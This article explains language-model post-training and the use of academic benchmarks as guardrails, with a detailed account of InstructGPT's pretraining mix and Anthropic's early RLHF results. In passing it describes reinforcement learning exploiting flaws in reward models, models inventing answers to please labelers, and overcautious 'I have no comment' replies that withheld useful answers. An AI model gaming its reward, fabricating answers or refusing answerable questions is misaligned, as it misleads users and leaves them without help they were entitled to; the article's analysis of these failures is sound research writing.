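# Academic benchmarks as guardrails in the post-training of language models

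## How post-training works and why benchmarks are used to check it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what someone asks. Post-training includes all later training, and turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, behaves within certain limits and, in newer systems, reasons at length before answering.

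Post-training changes the same parameters that store what the model learned in pretraining, so it can harm the model's abilities as well as improve them. Many developers therefore run standard public tests, called benchmarks, before and after post-training. A drop in a benchmark score after a change in training is called a benchmark regression. The desire to avoid regressions has influenced how several well-known models were trained, most clearly OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

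### One prompt through the stages

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2026) prompts a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. This behaviour is expected, because pretraining trains a model to continue text the way the web does, and the web is full of such loosely connected text.

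Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts and good answers, written by people or other models, and trains the model on them with the same next-token objective as before. The loss usually covers only the answers, so that the model learns to respond rather than imitate users' questions. The learning rate is 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. For the 2006 prompt, a training example might be a one-line answer naming Bush, followed by a special token that ends the turn, which teaches the model to stop. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with about 13,000 prompts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. Two years later, Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples.

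Imitation only goes so far, since it never shows the model which of two decent answers is better. Suppose the fine-tuned model sometimes produces answer A, a full sentence with the dates of Bush's two terms, and sometimes answer B, just the name. Both are correct. Human labelers pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Training fits the gap between two such numbers to the odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other:

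P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A should win half the time when the gap is zero and about 88% of the time when it is 2. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, so the reward model was learning from noisy data.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model receives a prompt without an example answer and samples an answer, which the reward model scores. An algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When Lambert asks Tülu 3 405B the 2006 question, it answers in two sentences, one naming Bush and the other giving the dates of his two terms.

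Developers have since added more stages to post-training. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer, so developers now run further reinforcement learning with that program in place of a reward model. By 2026 some laboratories, including Xiaomi and NVIDIA, were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one. The basic stages are still recognisable in these pipelines.

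### The KL penalty

A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and reinforcement learning is a strong enough optimiser to exploit whatever the stand-in gets wrong. The symptoms that Lambert lists include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. The usual precaution is to keep a frozen copy of an earlier version, normally the fine-tuned one, as a reference model. The developer then charges the new model for moving away from it:

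objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to its answers, π_ref for those of the reference model, and β for the price of moving. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), summed over all answers y

It equals zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

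Suppose the two answers about 2006 are the only possible ones, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the new model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and we can compare two weights for the divergence penalty.

| | Average reward | Penalty at β = 0.02 | Objective at β = 0.02 | Penalty at β = 2 | Objective at β = 2 |
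|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.5/0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Move to 0.9/0.1 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

At β = 0.02 the penalty is small, and the model gains a lot by moving. At β = 2 the penalty cancels most of the reward, and the model would have done better to stay where it was. InstructGPT was trained with β = 0.02, and its developers also tried 2. The best possible split gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. At β = 2, A gets roughly 0.62 and the other answer 0.38. At β = 0.02, A gets almost all of the probability.

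Real models have too many possible answers to sum over, so the training code estimates the divergence from samples. It draws an answer from the model in training and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that answer. In the example, this logarithm is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. Since A comes up nine times in ten, the average is again 0.37.

Researchers applied such a penalty to dialogue systems well before large language models became popular, and some recent recipes leave it out. The penalty protects abilities only crudely. It depends on how far the model's probabilities shift on the prompts in the reinforcement learning set, and it penalizes a given shift equally whether the result is a harmless change of tone or the loss of the ability to subtract. A developer therefore has to test subtraction directly to find out whether the model can still do it.

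### What a benchmark measures

The losses can be severe. Lambert recounts a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues that trained a model to follow written directions through city streets using compass terms such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Before training, the model got 80.8% of the left-and-right steps correct. After supervised fine-tuning, it got only 1.3% correct, a loss that a test using only compass directions would have missed because performance on those had improved. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised the left-and-right figure to 91.8%.

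A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with known answers and a scoring rule, that anyone can run. Three of the tests OpenAI used to check InstructGPT cover the main formats.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia, each with an answer that is a stretch of text in the passage. One passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". Exact match, the stricter of the two scoring rules, counts only answers identical to a reference answer. The other rule, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer):

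F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough", the scoring ignores "the" and counts four words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match would score it 0. OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark, introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which added over 50,000 questions that cannot be answered from the passage. The correct response to those questions is to abstain.

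DROP looks similar but requires some arithmetic, counting or sorting. In one passage from *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a painting sells for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question is how much more it sold for than the estimate. The answer, 4,300,000, does not appear in the passage, and a reading system of the time copied "$16.3 million" instead. Dua and colleagues also changed F1 so that an answer with the wrong number scores zero, however many other words match.

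*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) is a multiple-choice test. One item describes a bearded man talking to the camera and pulling faces, then offers four continuations. In one, he picks up a razor and starts to shave. In another, he is eating on a ladder. The score is accuracy, the percentage of items answered correctly. Guessing gets 25%, and people get 95.6%. A language model can take the test without writing anything, because the evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four endings and count the most likely one as its choice.

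Scores also depend on the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction. A few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples, which show the expected form of answer. The difference in scores between the two can be larger than the effect a developer is looking for. Ouyang and colleagues reported DROP scores for the largest GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT, before and after supervised fine-tuning. Zero-shot F1 fell from 27.5 to 15.8, while few-shot F1, with four solved passages in the prompt, went from 35.3 to 35.9. The few-shot result suggests that fine-tuning did not much harm the model's reading and arithmetic. A regression can mean that the model has lost an ability, or only that it now words its answers differently. Style may explain part of the zero-shot fall, because extra words lower F1 even when the answer is correct. If the reference is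 "25 to 44", the reply "The age group 25 to 44 had the second most people" scores only 0.5.

A small change in a benchmark score, such as a one-point drop, may be only noise. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, a later Allen Institute model, most post-training test scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points when the set-up was held constant.

These three tests are old, and developers in 2026 rely on harder ones, such as GPQA's science questions or Terminal-Bench's computer tasks. They often let the model reason at length before a grader checks the final answer. They still have to settle the scoring rule and the prompt before they can make a meaningful comparison.

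### Targets and guardrails

A developer can use a benchmark as a target, which is a score that training is meant to raise, or as a guardrail, which is a score that must not fall while training raises something else. The same test can serve either purpose. In the final stage of training Tülu 3, its developers used reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts, which made mathematics a target, and they wanted performance on the rest of their test suite to hold. A team trying to improve the model's conversation could instead use the mathematics tests as the guardrail.

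When a benchmark is used as a target, the pressure to raise its score can lead teams to take shortcuts, such as training on near copies of the questions or tuning the prompt for that test. Outsiders cannot tell which public benchmarks a laboratory has trained towards. A benchmark used as a guardrail avoids most of this pressure because nobody sets out to raise its score. But a team that tries fifty training recipes and keeps the one with the best guardrail scores has begun to optimise for them.

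Developers also usually use guardrails to measure the alignment tax, which is the performance a model loses when it is aligned. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax partly because developers might not adopt a technique that makes models perform much worse.

Put formally, a developer with guardrails wants the model m that does best on the target T, subject to a condition on every guardrail G:

maximise T(m), subject to G(m) ≥ G(m₀) − ε

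where m₀ is the model before the change and ε is the drop the developer will tolerate, which should at least cover the noise. Training does not normally optimise this directly. A benchmark score is a count of right answers, and it offers no smooth slope for the training algorithm to follow. The condition has to get into the design by some other route.

A developer can respond to a poor guardrail result by adding a term to the training objective, as OpenAI did when it mixed ordinary next-word training on pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. The developer can also use guardrails to set a coefficient such as β, by training several models at different values and keeping a value at which the target score rises and the guardrail scores don't fall. Another option is to change the data mix, for instance by putting some general text or old tasks back among the new examples.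 After training, the developer can use guardrail scores to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to keep. Lambert describes teams that try several learning rates and select the checkpoint that does best on a held-out set of tests. Finally, the developer can block a release because of a guardrail result. The later a guardrail is used, the less it can repair, because a new loss term changes what the model learns, whereas a check before release only informs the decision whether to release the model.

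All of these decisions depend on the scores, which raises two questions. Do the scores track the abilities that matter to users, few of whom need a model to copy a phrase out of a paragraph about rain? And which abilities can get worse while every score the developer watches stays steady, as the handling of left and right did in the navigation experiment?

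## InstructGPT: mixing in pretraining text to repair benchmark scores

In early 2021 OpenAI began beta testing its first InstructGPT model on its API, the paid service through which customers used GPT-3. The company had trained this model only on demonstrations, which are example answers to imitate. A year later, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on the API. The research paper, published that March, describes models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF.

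The roughly 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers trying out earlier models in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface. Labelers much preferred the resulting models to GPT-3, choosing the 175B InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. But in the first experiments, the models scored below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues responded by continuing to train the model on some of GPT-3's original pretraining text during reinforcement learning.

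### The combined objective

The method adds one term to the reward and the KL penalty:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of ln π(z)

In this formula, x is a customer's prompt, y is an answer written by the model in training, and r is the reward model's score. The β term is the KL penalty in its sampled form, with β set to 0.02. In the last term, z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, and ln π(z) is the log-probability the model gives that passage, which is what pretraining maximises. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this term, and Ouyang and colleagues used 27.8. They called the resulting models PPO-ptx, where PPO stands for proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm, and "ptx" marks the pretraining mix. With γ at zero, the models are plain PPO.

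Suppose a change to the parameters would raise the average reward by 0.5 and lower the average log-probability of pretraining passages by 0.01. As the formula is written, the last term falls by 27.8 × 0.01, or about 0.28, and the objective still rises. If the log-probability fell by 0.03 instead, the last term would fall by 0.83 and the objective would go down. The KL penalty is much smaller per unit, since a divergence of 0.03 subtracts only 0.0006 at β = 0.02. The KL penalty covers answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term covers general text. If the model gets worse at something that customers' prompts seldom call for, the reward and the KL penalty hardly change, but the pretraining term may fall.

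### One update, step by step

In each round of training, the model writes one answer to each of 512 prompts, and each prompt with its answer counts as one episode. The reward model scores the answer, and the code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, estimates the reward that the answer was likely to earn. PPO then raises the probability of tokens in answers that did better than expected and lowers it for tokens in answers that did worse. To limit how far each round can go, PPO gives no further credit for moving a token's probability in the same direction once it has changed by about 20% since the model wrote the answer.

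The code splits the 512 episodes into eight minibatches of 64 and goes through them once. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient, the direction to adjust the parameters to improve the reward part of the objective. It then computes the next-token gradient on 512 pretraining passages, eight per episode. It multiplies this pretraining gradient by 27.8, adds it to the PPO gradient, and uses the sum to update the parameters once. A full run of about 256,000 episodes takes about 500 rounds, 4,000 parameter updates and two million pretraining passages.

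Eight passages per episode was a compromise. With four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training even though γ stayed the same, because a smaller sample gives a rougher estimate of the gradient. With 32, the model got better human ratings in preliminary runs, but training took several times as long. Using eight doubled the training time compared with plain PPO. Even so, training the 175B PPO-ptx model took only 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

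OpenAI also used pretraining text before reinforcement learning, when it fine-tuned the starting model on the demonstrations for two epochs (passes through the data) with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Plain PPO started from the same model, so its scores fell despite this earlier use of pretraining data.

### Choosing γ on the small model

Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for γ on the 1.3B model and measured the SQuADv2 and DROP scores and the reward on held-out prompts. Both benchmark scores recovered when γ was 20 or more. The reward fell as γ rose, but only slightly at values large enough for the scores to recover, and labelers' ratings barely depended on the exact value. The team chose 27.8 for all three model sizes.

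A larger KL penalty would have been simpler, since it needs no extra data. To test it, the team set γ to zero and raised β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. They used GPT-3 as the reference model, so the penalty pulled towards the model whose scores they wanted to recover. SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. Results were similar with the fine-tuned model as the reference. Customers' prompts seldom resemble a SQuAD passage, which may be why a penalty computed on them improved the score so little.

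The KL penalty still helped when pretraining text was mixed in. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02. Mixing also made training steadier and the results less dependent on the learning rate. Without it, every run above a certain learning rate broke down.

However, when the team trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, with three random seeds, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The pretraining term slowed the decline but did not stop it, so a γ high enough for one run may be too low for a longer one.

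### The 175B scores

The team picked γ for its effect on SQuADv2 and DROP, so the recovery of those two scores is weak evidence that mixing preserves abilities in general. It is still some evidence, because tuning a single coefficient leaves little room to overfit two tests with more than 21,000 questions between them. The team also ran the sweeps on the 1.3B model, which makes the 175B scores a partial check. Scores on datasets that weren't used to choose γ are a better check.

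The table gives the 175B results from Ouyang and colleagues. BLEU, the translation score, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. QuAC tests whether a model can answer linked questions about a passage, and WSC tests whether it can tell which noun a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Used to choose γ? | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | Yes | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
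| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | Yes | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | Yes | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | Yes | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | No | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | No | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| QuAC, few-shot (F1) | No | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
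| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy, %) | No | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| WSC, few-shot (accuracy, %) | No | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |

The repair carries over fairly well to the tests that the team did not use for tuning. Plain PPO lost 13.35 BLEU points on few-shot translation, and mixing restored 10.18 of them, about three quarters. Scores on QuAC and HellaSwag ended above GPT-3's. The WSC score came within a point of GPT-3's, but the test has only 104 questions, so one question is worth about a point. QuAC is so similar to SQuADv2 that its recovery adds little evidence. Translation is more persuasive because it has the least in common with the tuning tests.

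The alignment tax affected only some benchmarks. On RTE, which tests whether a conclusion follows from a passage, plain PPO beat GPT-3 by 71.1% to 61.4% in the few-shot setting, and the two tied at 94.4% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The reward model had started as a 6B GPT-3 fine-tuned on several public datasets, including DROP and QuAC. This might have protected performance on those two benchmarks, but training against the reward model's scores still lowered it.

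Mixing in pretraining text recovered much more of the few-shot loss than the zero-shot loss. On DROP, it restored about three quarters of the points that PPO had lost few-shot, but only 2.15 of the 14.45 lost zero-shot. The contrast was even clearer in the 6B models, whose few-shot SQuADv2 score rose from 52.34 with PPO to 63.78 with PPO-ptx, slightly above GPT-3's 62.33. Their zero-shot score stayed at about 47, some eleven points below GPT-3's.

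The few-shot recovery suggests, as the SFT scores on DROP did, that the zero-shot gap comes more from how the model words its answers than from a lost ability to read. The evaluation code also cut each answer off at the first line break, which made wording matter more. When a SQuADv2 passage did not contain the answer, the model was instructed to reply with the fixed phrase "Not in background", but a model trained to please labelers may have answered anyway. A reader might not mind the wording of these replies but would mind an invented answer.

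The SFT column shows roughly how much supervised fine-tuning can lower scores before any reinforcement learning. It accounts for 11.74 of the 14.45 points that separate PPO from GPT-3 on zero-shot DROP, but only 3.85 of 17.80 on few-shot SQuADv2 and 4.86 of 13.35 on few-shot translation, where most of the loss came later. These splits are rough because the column appears to describe a comparison model that OpenAI trained for 16 epochs, while reinforcement learning started from a model trained for two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in. The difference between the two models may be large. At 1.3B, the few-shot SQuADv2 score in the SFT column is twelve points below GPT-3's, yet the longer runs at that size began above GPT-3's score. Fewer epochs and a little pretraining text apparently prevented most of that early loss.

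### What the repair cost

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people might answer with common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. "I have no comment" is a true answer but an unhelpful one, so the stricter score counts only answers that are both true and informative. TruthfulQA wasn't used to set γ, and mixing in pretraining text mostly lowered the stricter score. The table gives the share of answers that met this standard with plain PPO and then with PPO-ptx. The question-and-answer prompt contains six solved examples. The instruction prompt tells the model to avoid myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain.

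| Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.524 → 0.285 | 0.574 → 0.464 | 0.752 → 0.689 |
| Instruction | 0.559 → 0.339 | 0.187 → 0.350 | 0.382 → 0.494 |
| Both | 0.789 → 0.242 | 0.704 → 0.399 | 0.588 → 0.315 |

GPT-3 scored between 0.186 and 0.267 across the same nine combinations, so the PPO-ptx models still scored higher, sometimes only narrowly. Mixing lowered the score in seven of the nine. The exceptions were the 6B and 175B models under the instruction prompt. Without mixing, these models gave true answers 93% and 88% of the time, but seldom informative ones, presumably because they kept declining to comment. Mixing reduced the share of true answers to 73% at 6B and about 82% at 175B, but more of the answers were both true and informative.

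The figures come from an automatic grader. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains. If the grader overstated the gains of plain PPO more than those of PPO-ptx, mixing in pretraining text lowers truthfulness less than the figures suggest. By human ratings, which are a better guide, the PPO models made small but significant gains over GPT-3 in truthful and informative answers, except that the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of its size. Mixing therefore seems to have wiped out the gain for the smallest model.

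This is roughly what one would expect, since the pretraining term trains the model to predict online text, where people repeat the myths in TruthfulQA. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing in pretraining data may make undesirable behaviours more likely where the data contains them. They suggest filtering toxic text out of the mix, or adding synthetic instructions to it.

Scores on their bias tests also moved back towards the base model's. Winogender consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic who "had completed the repair". Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly a model divides its probability between the two versions, on a scale where 1 means no preference. At 175B, GPT-3 scored 0.735, plain PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, a similar test, the figures were 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413. By this measure, moving back towards the base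 model improved results, whereas on TruthfulQA it mostly worsened them.

The toxicity results only weakly support the warning. Without special instructions in the prompt, the 175B models had toxicity scores of 0.228 with PPO and 0.234 with PPO-ptx, compared with 0.231 for GPT-3. With instructions to produce offensive text, mixing in pretraining text raised the 6B model's score from 0.382 to 0.512 but slightly lowered the 175B model's score.

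Mixing in pretraining text did not change labelers' preferences much on prompts written for InstructGPT, but on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO.

### The adoption argument

OpenAI accepted the longer training and the lower TruthfulQA scores because it worried that people would choose unaligned models if alignment made models worse at tasks they care about. This loss of performance is called an alignment tax, and the idea predates InstructGPT. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, later one of the paper's authors, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains it with two extreme cases. If aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If it removes all performance,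 the aligned system is useless. In all other cases, people have to choose between alignment and performance.

Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, set out a stronger version in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023. Several companies sell language models of roughly equal ability, and no rule requires the companies to align them. Customers can easily switch APIs, so those who need a particular capability will move to whichever company provides it best. Even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since being 10% more expensive than a competitor could lose a company many customers over time. The argument also holds without competition, because a monopolist earns less from a worse model and so has a reason to skip the step that made it worse.

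Leike proposed measuring the tax by the extra computation the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computation, which is a tax of 100%. A gap in F1 does not measure how much extra computation would make up for a regression.

A customer notices a bad translation at once, while the benefits of alignment may go to other people or come later. Some customers may never test the translation and only compare published scores. A company could then lose sales over a regression even if the benchmark measured nothing useful well, so a developer who wanted aligned models to spread would have good reason to protect the score. Ouyang and colleagues also wanted to avoid giving developers of highly capable future AI systems an incentive to leave them unaligned.

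Still, the argument shows only that a tax on things customers value is dangerous. It doesn't show that SQuADv2 and DROP measure those things, and Leike's own example suggests that benchmark scores can differ widely from what customers value. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and the competitors saw wider adoption. Leike notes that this is only a correlation. In any case, a reading test would not measure how useful a model is for legitimate requests. Leike also concedes that standard benchmarks capture usability badly, and thinks the tax on usability was strongly negative because base models are so awkward to work with. He limits the argument to markets, and thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment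 research.

### What customers asked for

The paper contains evidence that the guardrail tests were far from what customers used the API for. Contractors sorted a large sample of the API prompts into ten uses. Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, and brainstorming 11.2%. Classification and question answering made up about 18%, mostly open questions with no passage attached. Closed question answering, where the question is about a supplied text, is the closest use to SQuADv2 and DROP, and it made up 2.6%. Translation had no category, and over 96% of the data was in English.

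Ouyang and colleagues also tested training on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public datasets rewritten as instructions. They fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each and kept the checkpoints that their reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models beat GPT-3 when it had no special prompt, but only matched it when it had a well-chosen one. They did slightly worse than the SFT baseline, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts.

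The comparison favored InstructGPT. The test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, though from different customers, and the people who judged the answers followed instructions from the same team. Still, it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to these advantages alone. Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for it. Researchers build public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically, and these datasets seldom cover as wide a range of requests as real users make.

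This finding is stronger evidence against using public datasets as training targets than against using them as guardrails. Few people would train a model for customers on DROP alone, but a sudden fall in its DROP score could still be a sign of damage that matters elsewhere. The comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx is more directly relevant to guardrails, because at 175B the two models were 18 F1 points apart on few-shot SQuADv2, yet labelers liked them about equally.

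The preference data cannot show that customers did not need the repair, because it could hardly have detected the need. Closed question answering and extraction together made up 4.5% of prompts. If labelers had preferred PPO-ptx 70% of the time on those prompts and 50% of the time on all the others, its overall win rate would have been 50.9%. The margins of error on the paper's win rates are around three or four points. Plain PPO could therefore have been much worse for a customer who only extracted figures from documents, without moving the average. A benchmark for that skill would detect the loss. The best argument for guardrails like SQuADv2 seems to be that they protect minority uses.

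The prompt counts are also limited because they come from the Playground, where people try things out, and OpenAI left out the prompts that customers' products sent in regular use. A company that had built a product on the API might well send more classification and extraction prompts than someone experimenting in a browser, and the adoption argument is about that sort of customer.

The success of InstructGPT on the API also can't show whether the repair helped adoption, because the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method, according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement. A reply to the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* passed on OpenAI's description of the method. OpenAI made text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models it sold, by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.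 It used PPO for the successor, text-davinci-003.

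## Anthropic's early assistants and later counts of what post-training loses

OpenAI treated the fall in InstructGPT's scores as damage to repair. Anthropic was training assistants at about the same time and reported hardly any damage in its larger models. One company may have had a better training method, or they may have measured different things.

### The cost of a prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, started with the mildest form of alignment, a prompt. Two of them wrote it in an ad hoc way, as 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A base model given this text before a user's question tends to answer in the same manner. The prompt does not change the model's parameters, so any drop in its test score comes from the new manner rather than from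 damage done by training.

A long prompt takes up space and computing time in every conversation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would avoid that, but it teaches something different. A model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that texts tend to look like the list, and does not open with 64. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to make the predictions that a prompted model makes:

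loss = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. In practice the prompted 52B model supplied the target probabilities for models of every size. Half of the text came from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

Askell and colleagues tested seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For coding, they gave two tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, to versions of the models with extra training on Python. HumanEval supplies the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the evaluator runs the code the model writes. On both tests, the prompt made the smaller models clearly worse and the 13B and 52B models better. They suspect that the prompt confuses small models.

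The gain for large models is harder to interpret because the prompted models also saw each problem in a different form, as a dialogue in which the assistant says it has tested the function and knows it is correct. That statement alone might lead a large model to write better code, since working code often follows such claims in the text it learned from.

Scores on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage, fell slightly at every model size, both with the prompt and after context distillation. Askell and colleagues found that the layout of the passages affected scores far more than the prompt or the distillation did. The original release is all in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation and "didn't" split in two. A second version restores normal typography, and a third turns each passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. A developer who tested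 the base model in one layout and the aligned model in another could find a large alignment tax, or a large gain, that had nothing to do with alignment.

### Alignment bonuses

Prompting is a weak intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger ones might still reduce a model's capabilities. A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported results for RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected two sets of human comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The team trained reward models on both sets and then ran reinforcement learning, starting from context-distilled models.

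Bai and colleagues tested the trained models on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard halves of ARC (school science), Lambada and TriviaQA. The small models scored lower than their base models, a loss the paper calls a "severe" alignment tax. The 13B and 52B models did better than their base models on the zero-shot average and about equally well on the few-shot average. The paper calls the gains "alignment bonuses" and reports them under a heading that includes the words "Essentially No Cost to Performance".

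TriviaQA was the exception, since the large models got worse at it. It is also the only one of the seven tests that requires free-form answers to factual questions. Five of the others are multiple-choice, and Lambada requires a single-word answer. The average score across all seven still rose.

RLHF also raised the HumanEval scores of large Python models and lowered those of small ones, even though the human comparisons contained almost no code. This suggests that training on conversation need not damage a specialised skill. However, the 52B base code model scored slightly higher than its RLHF version when prompted with a couple of coding examples.

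Small size alone may not have caused the severe taxes. Nearly all the human comparisons were between replies from 52B models, so the reward model was trained on little text that resembled a small model's writing. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the options explicitly, which Bai and colleagues found helps large models and hurts small ones. They admit that this layout makes scores seem to jump suddenly with size, which is arguably misleading.

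### Why InstructGPT lost more

Model size can't explain why Anthropic's results differed from OpenAI's. InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model, yet it lost nearly 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2 when its post-training included no pretraining text.

Both companies compared their trained models with base models, which are awkward to use without examples. Anthropic's zero-shot gain disappeared once both models were given solved examples, and on coding, a prompt helped as much as RLHF did. Much of the bonus therefore probably came from the trained model being better at recognizing what the task was. This doesn't explain InstructGPT's loss, because InstructGPT scored lower than its base model even where both had examples to follow.

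Test format is a better candidate explanation. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning narrows the range of things a model is likely to write, so every answer a rigid test permits may be unlikely. When they tried to measure gender bias with sentences like "The CEO was a", their RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than the base models to continue with a gendered word, and the measurement became mostly noise. This affects multiple-choice tests less, because the model only has to rank the options, whereas SQuADv2, DROP and translation require it to write the answer in the expected words.

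Anthropic did not protect its scores with a stronger KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. Bai and colleagues say the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty would reduce the reward by at most 0.1 units at their setting and 2 units at OpenAI's. They thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. They also did not mix in pretraining text during reinforcement learning.

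Two other differences in training could matter more. Anthropic did not use supervised training on human demonstrations, the stage at which part of InstructGPT's drop on benchmarks appeared. Anthropic also trained reward models of up to 52B parameters, while OpenAI's went up to only 6B, and Anthropic's experiments showed that larger reward models are harder to exploit. OpenAI's 175B model may therefore have exploited its 6B reward model more than Anthropic's models could exploit theirs.

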